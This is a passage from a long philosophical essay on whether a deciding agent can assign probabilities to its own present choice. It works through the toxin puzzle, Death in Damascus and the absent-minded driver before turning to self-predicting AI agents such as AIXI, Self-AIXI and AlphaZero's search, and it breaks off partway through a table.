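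Both diagrams show the same act at the same hour. If the noon diagram is right, drinking is a later choice, which the woman can only forecast on Monday, and she should be nearly certain that she won't drink. If the midnight diagram is right, drinking is part of Monday's choice, and the crowding-out thesis applies to it while she makes up her mind.

Someone who leaves the triangle out of the midnight diagram has to draw an arrow from Tuesday's drink back to Monday's scan. This arrow, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow", means only that one decision caused both, although it makes the drink appear to affect the past. He compares the puzzle to a story in which smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes cancer. A person who knew this would do well not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

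### What is left of Spohn's principle

Spohn calls a model that includes the agent's own decisions *reflexive*. In such a model, each act comes from exactly one decision, but one decision can settle several acts and can come long before them. A decision can also have effects besides the acts it settles, as when a person's face shows what she intends.

An agent in a reflexive model knows her own state of mind and believes that she will act rationally. She can therefore have probabilities for all her acts, including the one she is deciding on. Spohn still keeps a narrower form of the principle he defended in 1977. He removes the agent's present decision from the model, along with the probabilities of the acts it settles, and uses what remains to determine her best act. The woman in the toxin puzzle may believe that she will drink, but that belief results from her decision, so it can't help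 her decide.

The agent can still assign probabilities to acts she will decide on later. Spohn adds that predicting such an act and planning it can be the same thing. Suppose the woman plans to take an umbrella on Wednesday if she then thinks it will rain. Her choice depends on what she will believe on Wednesday, so her plan could equally be described as a prediction of what she will do in each case.

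### Whether she can close the matter on Monday

One might object that nobody can settle on Monday what she will be free to settle again on Tuesday. Spohn grants that a person may have difficulty "being really decided so early". By his high standard, she is decided only if she intends to keep to her decision until the time comes, refuses to reconsider it, and doesn't even think that she might.

He illustrates the standard with a woman who sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer wants to. An observer can say that she decided twice whether to marry. But when she promised, she could not have expected to decide again, because that would have meant she had not yet decided.

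Spohn uses everyday examples to support his claim that people do decide early. He often goes to bed with a plan and carries it out the next morning, and people fix their holidays months ahead. But someone who has booked a holiday still has a reason to go when the day arrives. The woman with the toxin has only the money as a reason, and by noon she either has it or has lost it. So the examples show that a decision can come long before an act, but not that it can survive once the reason for it has gone.

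Each diagram also seems correct if the woman accepts it. If she regards the matter as settled on Monday, there is no noon decision for her to forecast. If she expects to decide at noon, she forecasts that she won't drink, and then she can't settle the matter on Monday. Levi's condition for an option doesn't show which diagram is right, because it requires her to fully believe that she would drink if she decided to, and that is what is in doubt. She would have some ground for the midnight diagram if she had always gone through with unpleasant plans after the reason for them had passed, but few people have a record like that.

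Spohn applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem, where a decision can last even longer. A person may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing 1,000 dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if the predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Spohn recommends taking only the closed box, arguing that the person's decision may have influenced the prediction. But the person may first hear of the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed all along without having thought about it, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them.

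He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. It also fits badly with the crowding-out thesis. If her thinking only uncovers a decision she has already made, she is finding out what she will do, and it is unclear why she shouldn't have a credence about it in the meantime.

### A man who keeps changing his mind

In the toxin puzzle, one choice extends over a night, while in Death in Damascus a single choice seems to break into many parts. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

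Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) quotes the version of Death in Damascus published in 1978 by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who added that Death works from an appointment book. The book was written weeks earlier from reliable predictions of where each person would be. The man knows this, and he dies only if the book names the city he is in.

Suppose the predictions are right 90 per cent of the time for either city, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. The man is leaning towards Aleppo and puts his chance of going there at 0.7. The chance that the book says Aleppo is then

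0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

He can't change the book now. By his present beliefs, he would survive in Aleppo with probability 0.34 and in Damascus with probability 0.66, so he begins to lean towards Damascus. But his new leaning is also evidence about the book. If it made him 70 per cent sure of staying, his chance of survival would be 0.66 in Aleppo and 0.34 in Damascus, and Aleppo would look better again. If *p* is his probability of going to Aleppo, his chance of survival is 0.9 − 0.8*p* there and 0.1 + 0.8*p* in Damascus. The two are equal, at 0.5 each, only when *p* is 0.5.

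This is awkward for anyone who thinks the probability of an act is of no use in choosing it. The 0.7 affects the value of both cities, but only through the man's opinion about the book. The strong thesis rules out that opinion too, because the 0.7 can be calculated from it: (0.66 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7.

The man could avoid the problem by asking how likely he is to survive *given* that he goes to each city. The answer is 0.1 for both, whichever way he is leaning, so he would stop wavering. But he would then be treating his journey as evidence of what is already in the book. In causal decision theory, which both Spohn and Joyce accept, an act's value depends only on what it is likely to bring about. Spohn's ordinary models treat anything that an act can't affect as independent of the act, so the man would need an opinion about the book that doesn't depend on any forecast of what he will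 do. He might have heard, for instance, that most of Death's recent appointments were in Aleppo. He would then stay in Damascus, but it is hard to say why he should ignore the evidence of his own leaning.

### Deliberation in steps

Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that takes time, during which the agent's probabilities for her acts shift. At each step she compares an act with what she currently expects from her situation as a whole, which is the average value of her acts weighted by how likely she is to do each. She raises the probability of acts that are better than this average and lowers the probability of acts that are worse. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives one simple rule of this kind:

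new P(act) = old P(act) × value of the act ÷ average value

For the man in Damascus, the average at the start is 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.436. His new probability of going to Aleppo is 0.7 × 0.34 ÷ 0.436, or about 0.55. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Step | Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
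| 1 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under this rule he drifts to an even split and stays there, without ever swinging back towards Aleppo. A rule with bigger adjustments could carry him past the even split and back again. According to Armendt, these swings still die out under plausible conditions, for instance if the adjustments get smaller over time.

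An example from Skyrms provides another argument for the even split. A demon tries to predict which of two acts a player will choose and punishes her if he is right. The player knows that she will choose whichever act is better by her final beliefs. If she also knows how she would break a tie, she has no consistent set of probabilities. If she doesn't know, the only consistent set makes the acts equally good. In Death in Damascus, that means a probability of 0.5 for each city. If the man were certain he would go to one city, the other would be the better choice, so anyone who is sure of his own rationality must be unsure where he will go. This supports the weak thesis in cases of this kind but counts against the strong one, because the man still has an exact probability for each city.

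### What the figures mean when the shifting stops

Joyce thinks the man should not act on his first calculation. At the start he prefers Damascus while expecting to go to Aleppo, so he can't also be confident that he will do what he thinks best. Joyce also requires him to take in all freely available evidence before he acts, and he has ignored some, because his new preference for Damascus is evidence about which city the book lists. He stops learning from his own leanings only at the even split, and he may then go to either city.

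Joyce says that while the shifting lasts, the probabilities of acts are "just predictions about future behavior", based on the assumption that a person's present motives are a guide to the motives she will end up with. When the shifting stops, he says, the probabilities measure how strongly her motives favor each act and are no longer straightforward predictions.

The difference is easier to see if the ride to Aleppo is unpleasant enough to take 0.1 off its value. The cities are then equally good, at 0.45 each, when the man's probability of going to Aleppo is about 0.44. He leans slightly towards Damascus, although he doesn't think it the better choice. On Joyce's account, he believes that about 44 per cent of people with his motives would ride to Aleppo, but he need not believe that there is a 44 per cent chance that he will. This brings Joyce closer to Levi than one might expect, because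 a credence that was a forecast throughout the deliberation may stop being one when only the final pick is left.

The final figure can also depend on what a person counts as evidence. Joyce discusses an assassin in a case adapted from the philosopher Andy Egan. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those who have it, 70 per cent shoot, and of the rest, 10 per cent do. A hit is worth 10 to the assassin, a miss −10, and not shooting 0, so she is indifferent when she thinks the lesion as likely as not. She can reach that point in two ways:

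- If she lets her leaning tell her something new about herself and keeps fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, she ends up with a 60 per cent probability of shooting.
- If she keeps fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, she ends up at 40 per cent.

Joyce prefers 40 per cent but has no principled argument against 60. So the statistics alone don't settle how likely the agent should think she is to shoot. That also depends on how free she thinks she is from the causes that act on everyone else.

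Armendt disagrees with Joyce about when a person may act. Armendt thinks causal decision theory gives the right answer at every step for the beliefs the agent has at that step. If the gates close while the man is at 0.55, he should stay in Damascus, since staying is worth 0.54 to him and leaving is worth 0.46. Thinking takes time, and sometimes it is rational to stop. In practice the two views differ little, because someone who sees where the swings are heading can just pick a city.

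Schwarz describes a harder case for anyone who insists on reaching the even split. Death now predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure where he will go. He survives with probability 0.4 if he commits to one city, and he dies if he deliberates until he is unsure. He ought to commit to a city, even though he will then think the other one safer.

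### One step or the whole process

If the man has a probability for going to Aleppo at every stage of deciding whether to go, the strong thesis seems false of him. Liu and Price reply in a footnote that "deliberation" can mean the whole process or what happens at each step, when the agent revises a half-formed intention. After one step, the man's leaning towards Aleppo is 0.55, a fact about himself that he can believe and use as evidence in the next step. But while he is revising the leaning, he isn't trying to discover what it will be, because he is changing it. Ramsey's contrast between making something true and finding out whether it is true therefore still holds within each step.

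The man cannot predict his next step before he takes it. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate that 0.70 will become 0.55, but if he does the calculation and accepts the answer, he has already taken the step. The guest at the bed-and-breakfast was in much the same position when the owner asked what he expected to order that morning.

The reply works, but it concedes that the man can have a credence of 0.7 in going to Aleppo while he is still wondering whether to go, which is what Hájek and Rabinowicz wanted to allow. It also requires deliberation to have real steps. Joyce calls talk of deliberation in his model "a crutch" and says that only the end state matters. Armendt reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius goes further, holding that an ideally rational person would always be in that state. Such a person would have no steps for the thesis to apply to.

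Spohn would leave the steps out for a different reason. Rabinowicz uses Death in Damascus as an example of a deliberation that can't settle because the agent's credences keep shifting. Spohn replied to him privately that decision theory doesn't describe how people deliberate, and that reply applies here too. His theory determines which act is best given the beliefs and desires a person has when she decides, and he leaves it to other theories to explain how she came to have them.

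A decision theory can reasonably start from an agent's final beliefs and ignore how she deliberated if her deliberation didn't affect those beliefs. But in Death in Damascus, the man's opinion about Death's appointment book still reflects how he has been leaning when he decides, so a theory that starts from his final beliefs starts from something his deliberation produced.

### Three sizes of choice

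Whether an act is a present choice or a later one therefore depends on how much counts as one choice:

| What counts as one choice | In the toxin puzzle | In Death in Damascus | What the agent may forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single step | Each shift in the woman's leaning | Each shift in the man's leaning | Everything beyond the current shift, including the act still under consideration |
| A whole deliberation | All her thinking until she makes up her mind | All the shifts until he makes up his mind | Only what a fresh deliberation will settle |
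| A held decision | Monday's decision and Tuesday's drink, if she has closed the matter | The decision and the whole ride, if he won't reconsider on the road | Only what she expects to decide again |

A single step is easiest to identify when a process has distinct steps, as when a language model writes one token at a time. For people, treating each step as the present choice makes the thesis nearly empty, because the diner could predict her wine the whole time she was choosing it. Levi's arguments require the present choice to be the whole deliberation, because the options he wants to keep open are red and white, not slight changes in how much she favours one of them.

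Whole deliberations are harder to count. Armendt points out that people deliberate on and off, for instance when an offer expires in two days. If the man in Damascus sleeps for an hour and then goes on weighing the same two cities, it seems natural to say he has resumed the same deliberation. If he makes up his mind before he sleeps and wakes with doubts, he has probably begun a second one, because his decision ended the first.

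But an agent can't always tell in advance which later acts her present choice settles. To know whether Monday's choice includes Tuesday's drink, the woman has to predict whether she will reconsider at noon. The man has the same difficulty when he mounts the camel, since he can turn back at any point on the road. If he expects to reconsider halfway, going on to Aleppo is a later choice, and he can assign it a probability before he leaves.

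## The absent-minded driver, who cannot tell the present choice from the next

Someone who forgets her earlier choices may not know whether her present choice is the first in a series or a later one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) built a puzzle on this in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the motorway and leave at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

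Any plan he makes has to treat the exits alike. If he plans to leave at every exit, he gets 0, and if he plans never to leave, he gets 1. He can do better by rolling a die at each exit. Suppose the roll tells him to drive on with probability *p*. He gets home if he drives on at the first exit and leaves at the second, and he ends up at the motel if he drives on twice, so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

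His expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when *p* is 2/3. He should therefore drive on if the die shows 1 to 4 and leave if it shows 5 or 6.

### What changes at an exit

Now he reaches an exit. In three trips under this plan, he comes to the first exit three times and to the second twice on average, so he puts the chance that this is the first at 3 in 5, or 0.6. He reconsiders what *p* should be from here on. At the first exit, a new *p* would be worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. At the second, it would be worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. Overall, it is worth

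0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

His expected payoff is highest when *p* is 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 gives only 1.6, so he now wants to leave on four faces of the die instead of two.

But nothing has happened that he didn't expect. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and he wants the same things as before. If he follows the new calculation at every exit, his trips will be worth 1 on average, the same as if he never left the motorway. He wouldn't stick to the new figure either. A driver who uses 1/3 is at the first exit with probability 0.75, and the same calculation then gives 1/2. The only figure he wouldn't revise is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 a trip.

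### Choosing for this exit only

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry denied that there is any inconsistency. Their argument has two premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). The first is that the driver, at an exit, can determine what he does "only there, and not at the other intersection". The second is that he knows that whatever reasoning holds at one exit also holds at the other. He should therefore choose for this exit and take his behaviour at the other as given.

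Suppose he expects to follow the plan at the other exit. If this is the first exit and he drives on, he will get 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, which averages 2. His choice then looks like this:

| What he does now | If this is the first exit (0.6) | If this is the second exit (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Drives on | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The driver gains nothing by departing from the plan, so he can roll the die as he intended. The calculation that favoured 1/3 changed his policy at both exits at once but kept the 0.6, which assumes that he followed the old plan at any exit he has already passed.

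More generally, if he expects to drive on at the other exit with probability *q*, the advantage of driving on here over leaving is (4 − 6*q*) ÷ (1 + *q*) (Yudkowsky 2016, *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*). He should leave if *q* is above 2/3 and drive on if it is below. He can do the same here as he expects to do at the other exit, without seeing a better choice, only if *q* is 2/3, much as the man in Damascus could settle only at an even split. But at 2/3 every probability of driving on is equally good here, so the calculation doesn't explain why he should choose 2/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry's explanation is that he can coordinate his choices at the two exits only before he sets out.

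Their answer relies on the distinction between a present choice and a predicted one. If the driver is at the first exit, his choice at the other is still to come. If he is at the second, his choice at the other is in the past and he has forgotten it. Neither is his present choice, so *q* is consistent with the crowding-out thesis in both cases.

Aumann and his colleagues had called it a "mysterious psychic process" for a driver to control his choice at an exit where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. They find it just as mysterious that a driver could change his mind at one exit and not take this as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They think each assumption has some appeal and neither is always right.

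The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed replacing the driver with two agents. Each is equally likely to act first and takes the other's behaviour as given. If both behave alike, each drives on with probability 2/3. In another solution, one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. Half the time the one who drives on comes first and the other then turns off for home, so the average payoff is 2. The driver can't achieve this, because he reasons in the same way at both exits. Even if he chooses for one exit at a time, he has to take into account that his two choices are alike.

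### How likely it is that this is the first exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry's answer also depends on the 0.6, which not everyone accepts. The disagreement comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a fair coin toss, and she can't remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" think that when she wakes, she should assign a probability of 1/3 to being woken only once, because on average only a third of wakings happen in that case. "Halfers" think she should stay at 1/2, because she has learned nothing about the coin.

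A thirder driver counts exits and gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first one. A halfer counts trips. A third of his trips end at the first exit, and on the rest he is equally likely to be at either exit, so his probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and driving on 5/3, so he no longer has reason to roll the die. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that a driver who counts this way has reason to abandon the plan even if he chooses for one exit at a time.

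In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) nevertheless argues that halfers face no paradox. When a halfer reaches an exit, he gives each of the three destinations the same chance as he did in the bar, so if he compares whole plans, he still prefers 2/3 and values it at 4/3. A thirder values the same plan at 1.6 once he reaches an exit, so he would refuse to give up the trip for 4/3, which he thought a fair price in the bar. Halfers and thirders can each follow either causal decision theory or evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about things it can't affect. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) shows that the four combinations lead to four different solutions.

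### The same reasons at both exits

Rabinowicz largely agrees with Aumann, Hart and Perry. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), he concludes that the inconsistency is only apparent. But in a note to his 2002 paper, he uses the driver's case to argue against the strong thesis. To work out the value of driving on, the driver needs to estimate what he does at the other exit. He expects to have the same beliefs and preferences there and to decide by the same procedure. He knows that these also determine what he does here, so the estimate "applies just as well to his current occasion of choice". If he gives driving on a probability of 2/3 at the other exit, he has the same grounds for giving it 2/3 at this one, which the strong thesis rules out.

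The rules of probability alone don't force this conclusion on the driver. In the runner's case they did, because his overall chance of a run fixed his chance of buying the ticket. The driver could consistently assign a probability to taking the other exit without assigning one to taking this exit. But he would then be accepting evidence about one exit and refusing it about the other, even though he can't tell which is which.

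The 0.6 makes this harder to defend. The driver calculated it from his probability of driving on at the *first* exit, and he thinks he is probably at that exit now, so he has already used a probability for what is probably his present choice. A defender of the thesis could say that it forbids only a probability for what he does "here", not one for what he does "at the first exit", even if these are the same act. This would save the thesis but would make it depend on how the driver describes his choice to himself.

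One might also reply that the 2/3 is the chance of a die roll rather than a credence about a choice. The driver's options are then leaving, driving on and rolling the die, and driving on after a roll is only a consequence of rolling. The thesis allows him a probability of driving on given that he rolls. But he can expect 2/3 at the other exit only if he is almost certain that he rolls the die there. The same reasons would make him almost certain that he rolls it here, and if he were completely certain, he would violate the weak thesis as well.

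### The driver as observer and as chooser

A more promising reply is that the driver has the estimate for this exit as an observer of himself but not as someone making a choice. Rabinowicz describes this view using a mind made up of modules, where one module estimates probabilities and another makes choices but receives only some of those estimates. This would explain how a person could seem to lose a well-supported credence when they start deliberating.

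As an observer, the driver thinks he drives on with probability 2/3 at either exit. When he chooses, he uses that probability for the other exit but ignores it for the one he is at. He can ignore it there because neither average in the table depends on how likely he is to leave now.

But the driver can easily work out the credence he is supposed to disregard. While choosing, he has a credence about what he does at the other exit, and he knows that the exits are alike. Either something stops him from inferring the same credence for his present choice, or he infers it and doesn't use it. If he infers it, he has a credence about his present choice while he is making it, and only the milder reading of the thesis is tenable. Rabinowicz also quotes Howard Sobel's comment that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we will do, we would find that we already had an opinion. Sobel thought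 nobody would claim that the opinion had only just formed, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

How well the reply works also seems to depend on where the driver gets his estimate. Suppose his car's log shows that he drove on at two thirds of the exits he reached last year. He has this evidence about both exits before he starts to deliberate. He can use it to predict his choice at the other exit and set it aside when choosing at this one, as Joyce says a deliberating agent may do with evidence about its own present act.

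Now suppose he has no log and has to predict his choice at the other exit by thinking through the problem he faces there. It is the same problem he faces here, so he can't finish the prediction until he has decided what to do. Until then, he has no credence about his choice at either exit. The strong thesis survives, but he can't use Aumann, Hart and Perry's method, which requires him to take his behaviour at the other exit as given while he compares leaving with driving on.

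### Settling both exits at once

The driver can avoid predicting his choice at the other exit if he treats both exits as one choice. In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why Aumann, Hart and Perry didn't simply have the driver remember or recalculate the best plan at each exit and carry it out. The driver would do this under *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, by how well the policy does from the start. He compares values of 4*p* − 3*p*², chooses *p* = 2/3, which gives the highest value, and doesn't need to know which exit he has reached.

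According to the post, choosing a plan for both exits has two advantages over choosing for one exit at a time. In some problems, several ways of behaving pass Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, but only one is the best plan. And if the driver has no die to randomize with, the best plan is to drive on at both exits, but no way of behaving passes the test. A driver who expects to drive on at the other exit should leave at this one, and a driver who expects to leave at the other should drive on at this one.

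This approach avoids Rabinowicz's difficulty because the driver makes no separate estimate for the other exit. His present choice is the whole policy, so the crowding-out thesis applies to all of it.

The driver still has to count each trip's payoff only once. A commenter on the post considers a driver who treats both exits as one choice but also lets the probability of being at the first exit vary with *p*. Each policy then seems to be worth (8*p* − 6*p*²) ÷ (1 + *p*), which is highest at *p* ≈ 0.53. As the commenter explains, this counts twice any trip that reaches both exits. Multiplying by 1 + *p*, the average number of exits he reaches on a trip, gives twice the value of the original plan, so *p* = 2/3 is best again.

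Treating the exits as one choice is natural if the driver can't reconsider on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of such problems, in which the decision maker is an organisation that must give the same instructions to agents who can't communicate. The organisation chooses once, and its agents carry out the instructions. But a driver at an exit may be free to depart from the original plan.

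Piccione and Rubinstein test this with a computer program that works out the driver's policy at each exit. Before the program acts, he can type Y to accept its result, or N to replace it with a program that uses some other probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the program gives a 2/3 probability of continuing and the alternative gives 1/3. If he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, his expected payoff is 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from typing Y. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that a program which computes the best plan can fail a reasonable test of rationality. But a driver who types N for this reason would also have typed it at the first exit, so he would have replaced the program before reaching the second. If he knows this, he can infer from being asked that he is at the first exit, and he should type Y because 2/3 is the better policy there.

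## Planning algorithms that choose one move and predict the rest

The designer of a planning program has to decide which actions the program will choose and which it will only predict. Many such programs choose one action, carry it out, observe the result and plan again. Evaluating that action requires an estimate of what the program will do afterwards. The man who wonders whether he will run on Saturday can work out when running will be best, as Spohn suggests, or look at his record, and a program can make its estimate in either of these ways.

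### Calculating later actions or learning them

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, calculates its later actions. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as it observes more. After a history *h* of actions and observations, it values an action *a* as

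Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ max Q(h′, a′)]

*e* is something the agent might observe next, including a reward *r*, and ξ(e | h, a) is its probability under AIXI's weighted mix of environments. The sum runs over every possible *e*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The history h′ is *h* with *a* and *e* added, and "max" picks out the best next action a′.

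AIXI carries out only the first action and then recalculates, so the later maxima are very confident forecasts of what it will do. If AIXI played as X in the three-move game, it would be certain of its own last move and would start whenever *q* was above 0.9. No computer could run AIXI, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at.

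Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined a variant called Self-AIXI that learns what it will do. It replaces the maximum with an average:

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ Σ ζ(a′ | h′) Q(h′, a′)]

The new symbol, ζ, is the agent's model of itself. Self-AIXI treats its own policy as unknown. It spreads its credence over many policies, and after each action it raises its credence in those that made the action likely. The probability ζ(a′ | h′) is the credence-weighted average of the probabilities that the policies assign to a′. The agent then takes the action *a* with the highest Q, which is the only maximisation it performs.

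The self-model also assigns a probability to the action the agent is about to take, but the agent doesn't use that probability to weight its options. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula, in which the ζ terms begin one step after the present one. The switch from choosing to predicting therefore always comes after one step, whether the steps are a day or a millisecond apart.

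Maximising over a single action can have the effect of maximising over several, because the agent's history contains its earlier improvements and its self-model comes to predict that it will go on making them. Adding one step of maximising to a forecast that already includes one has the effect of two steps, and the process repeats. Catt and colleagues also tested computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

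### What the convergence result needs

The main theorem in the paper says that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. By the agent's own beliefs about its environment, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time. The result has three conditions:

- The true environment is among those the agent considers.
- The agent's actual policy is among those its self-model considers.
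- The policy is "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly the self-model can do after actions the agent doesn't take.

The proof shows why the third condition is included. As the self-model learns to predict the agent's actions, choosing the best single action gains less and less over following the self-model's predictions. An agent that can't gain by changing one action is then close to the best overall, provided its self-model's predictions aren't too pessimistic about paths it never takes. Formally, the expected shortfall after the worst action may be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the actions the agent takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, the factor has to be below about 1.11.

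Suppose Self-AIXI takes X's part in the three-move game every day, cares only about that day's winnings, and is sure of Y. Its self-model initially gives a probability of 0.5 to going up at the last move. Starting therefore seems worth 5, so the agent stops and takes the 9. It would go up at the last move if it got there, but it never does, so its self-model gets no evidence about this. It wins 9 a day forever, while AIXI would win 10.

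Catt and colleagues conjectured that the third condition holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues have since shown that the condition fails for mixtures that include every program and favour the simple ones, the kind AIXI uses. The second condition is also difficult to meet, because the agent's policy depends on its self-model, so adding the policy to the self-model can change the policy. Wyeth and colleagues solved this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

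*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the need for the third condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ. If τ is 0.1 in the daily game, the agent starts by accident on 5 per cent of days. It learns that after starting it goes up at the end 95 per cent of the time, so starting yields 9.5 on average, and it begins to start on purpose. Because it still makes random moves, it averages about 9.48 a day instead of 10. If τ were 0.3, its last move would be only 85 per cent reliable, and it would do better to take the 9. This is consistent with Kim and Lee's theorem, which guarantees only that the agent will come within some margin of the best result, where the margin depends on τ.

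Kim and Lee's paper is mainly about another agent, AIQI, which has no self-model. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow. Its later choices affect that total, but its predictor assigns no probability to any action, present or later, so AIQI satisfies even the strong thesis. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour, provided the true pattern of rewards is among those it considers. So an agent can learn to choose well without assigning probabilities to its present options. One weakness is that when AIQI learns from a history that another agent produced, it may value each action by what would follow if that agent made the later choices.

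### What an action reveals about the agent who takes it

Before Self-AIXI values an action, it can first update its self-model as if it had taken that action. Whether it does so can change what it chooses. Suppose Professor Procrastinate thinks he is equally likely to be running a diligent policy or an idle one. The diligent policy accepts invitations with probability 0.8 and always writes the review. The idle one accepts with probability 0.2 and never writes it. His overall chance of accepting is 0.5, and if he accepts, the chance that he is diligent is

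(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Accepting is then worth 8, more than the 6 for declining. If he leaves out the update, his chance of writing the review stays at 0.5, so accepting is worth 5 and he declines.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the original paper omits the update, which would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist. They think the omission was probably unintended, and in their own version the agent updates.

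The 0.5 that the professor divides by is his credence in a present option. He needs only the 0.8, a conditional prediction, as a defender of the strong thesis may point out. But he calculated the 0.8 from his credence in each policy and how he would respond to the invitation under each one, and by the rules of probability those figures determine his credence in accepting. Anyone who applies the strong thesis to Self-AIXI therefore has to reject its self-model altogether, at least while it is choosing.

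Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents that also assign a probability to their present action. Each agent has a single set of hypotheses about which "universe" it is in, where a universe is a program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. One version plans ahead without limit, as AIXI does, and ignores its self-model in doing so. Another looks one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict everything after that. Neither version weights an action by its probability when deciding whether to take it.

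The probability lets the agent treat its own action as evidence. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An embedded agent believes with probability *c* that its opponent is an exact copy of itself, and it expects any other opponent to cooperate half the time. Its expected payoff is 2*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + *c* from cooperating and *c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 2 − *c* from defecting, so it cooperates if *c* is above one half. Self-AIXI can't reason this way because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

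To update on an action, an embedded agent divides by the probability it gave that action, so the probability can't be 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", a positive probability for every possible history. If the agent has at least two actions, this means that none of them can have a probability of 1. This is Rabinowicz's weak thesis, which must hold here for the formulas to make sense. As the agent learns its own policy, its forecast of its present action may get very close to certainty without reaching it.

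### Move probabilities in tree search

AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, uses forecasts of its present move to guide its search. For a given position, its neural network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each legal move. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes these probabilities as a "first glance" that sets the order in which the program searches the moves.

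The search consists of many simulated lines of play. At each position in a line, the program follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. Q is the average of the estimates the search has collected after that move, or W ÷ *n*, where W is their sum. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to W for every move in that line. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often, as *AlphaViT* (2024) explains.

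*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) says that the network's probabilities estimate AlphaZero's current policy. The network learns in training to match the results of the search, so its output for the position on the board is a forecast of the move the search is about to choose.

Rabinowicz suggested that a diner could use such a forecast to decide how much thought to give the cider. Spohn's side has a natural reply, which is that the forecast guides the search but doesn't enter the value of a move. The definition of Q supports this, since P appears nowhere in W ÷ *n*. But the program plays the most-tried move, and P affects how often it tries each one. Suppose *c* is 1 and the average values of three moves stay fixed. The search then divides its attempts roughly as follows:

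| Move | P | Q | Tries out of 100 | Tries out of 1,000 | Tries out of 100 if every P were one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.50 | 63 | 366 | 30 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.55 | 33 | 615 | 55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 | 4 | 19 | 15 |

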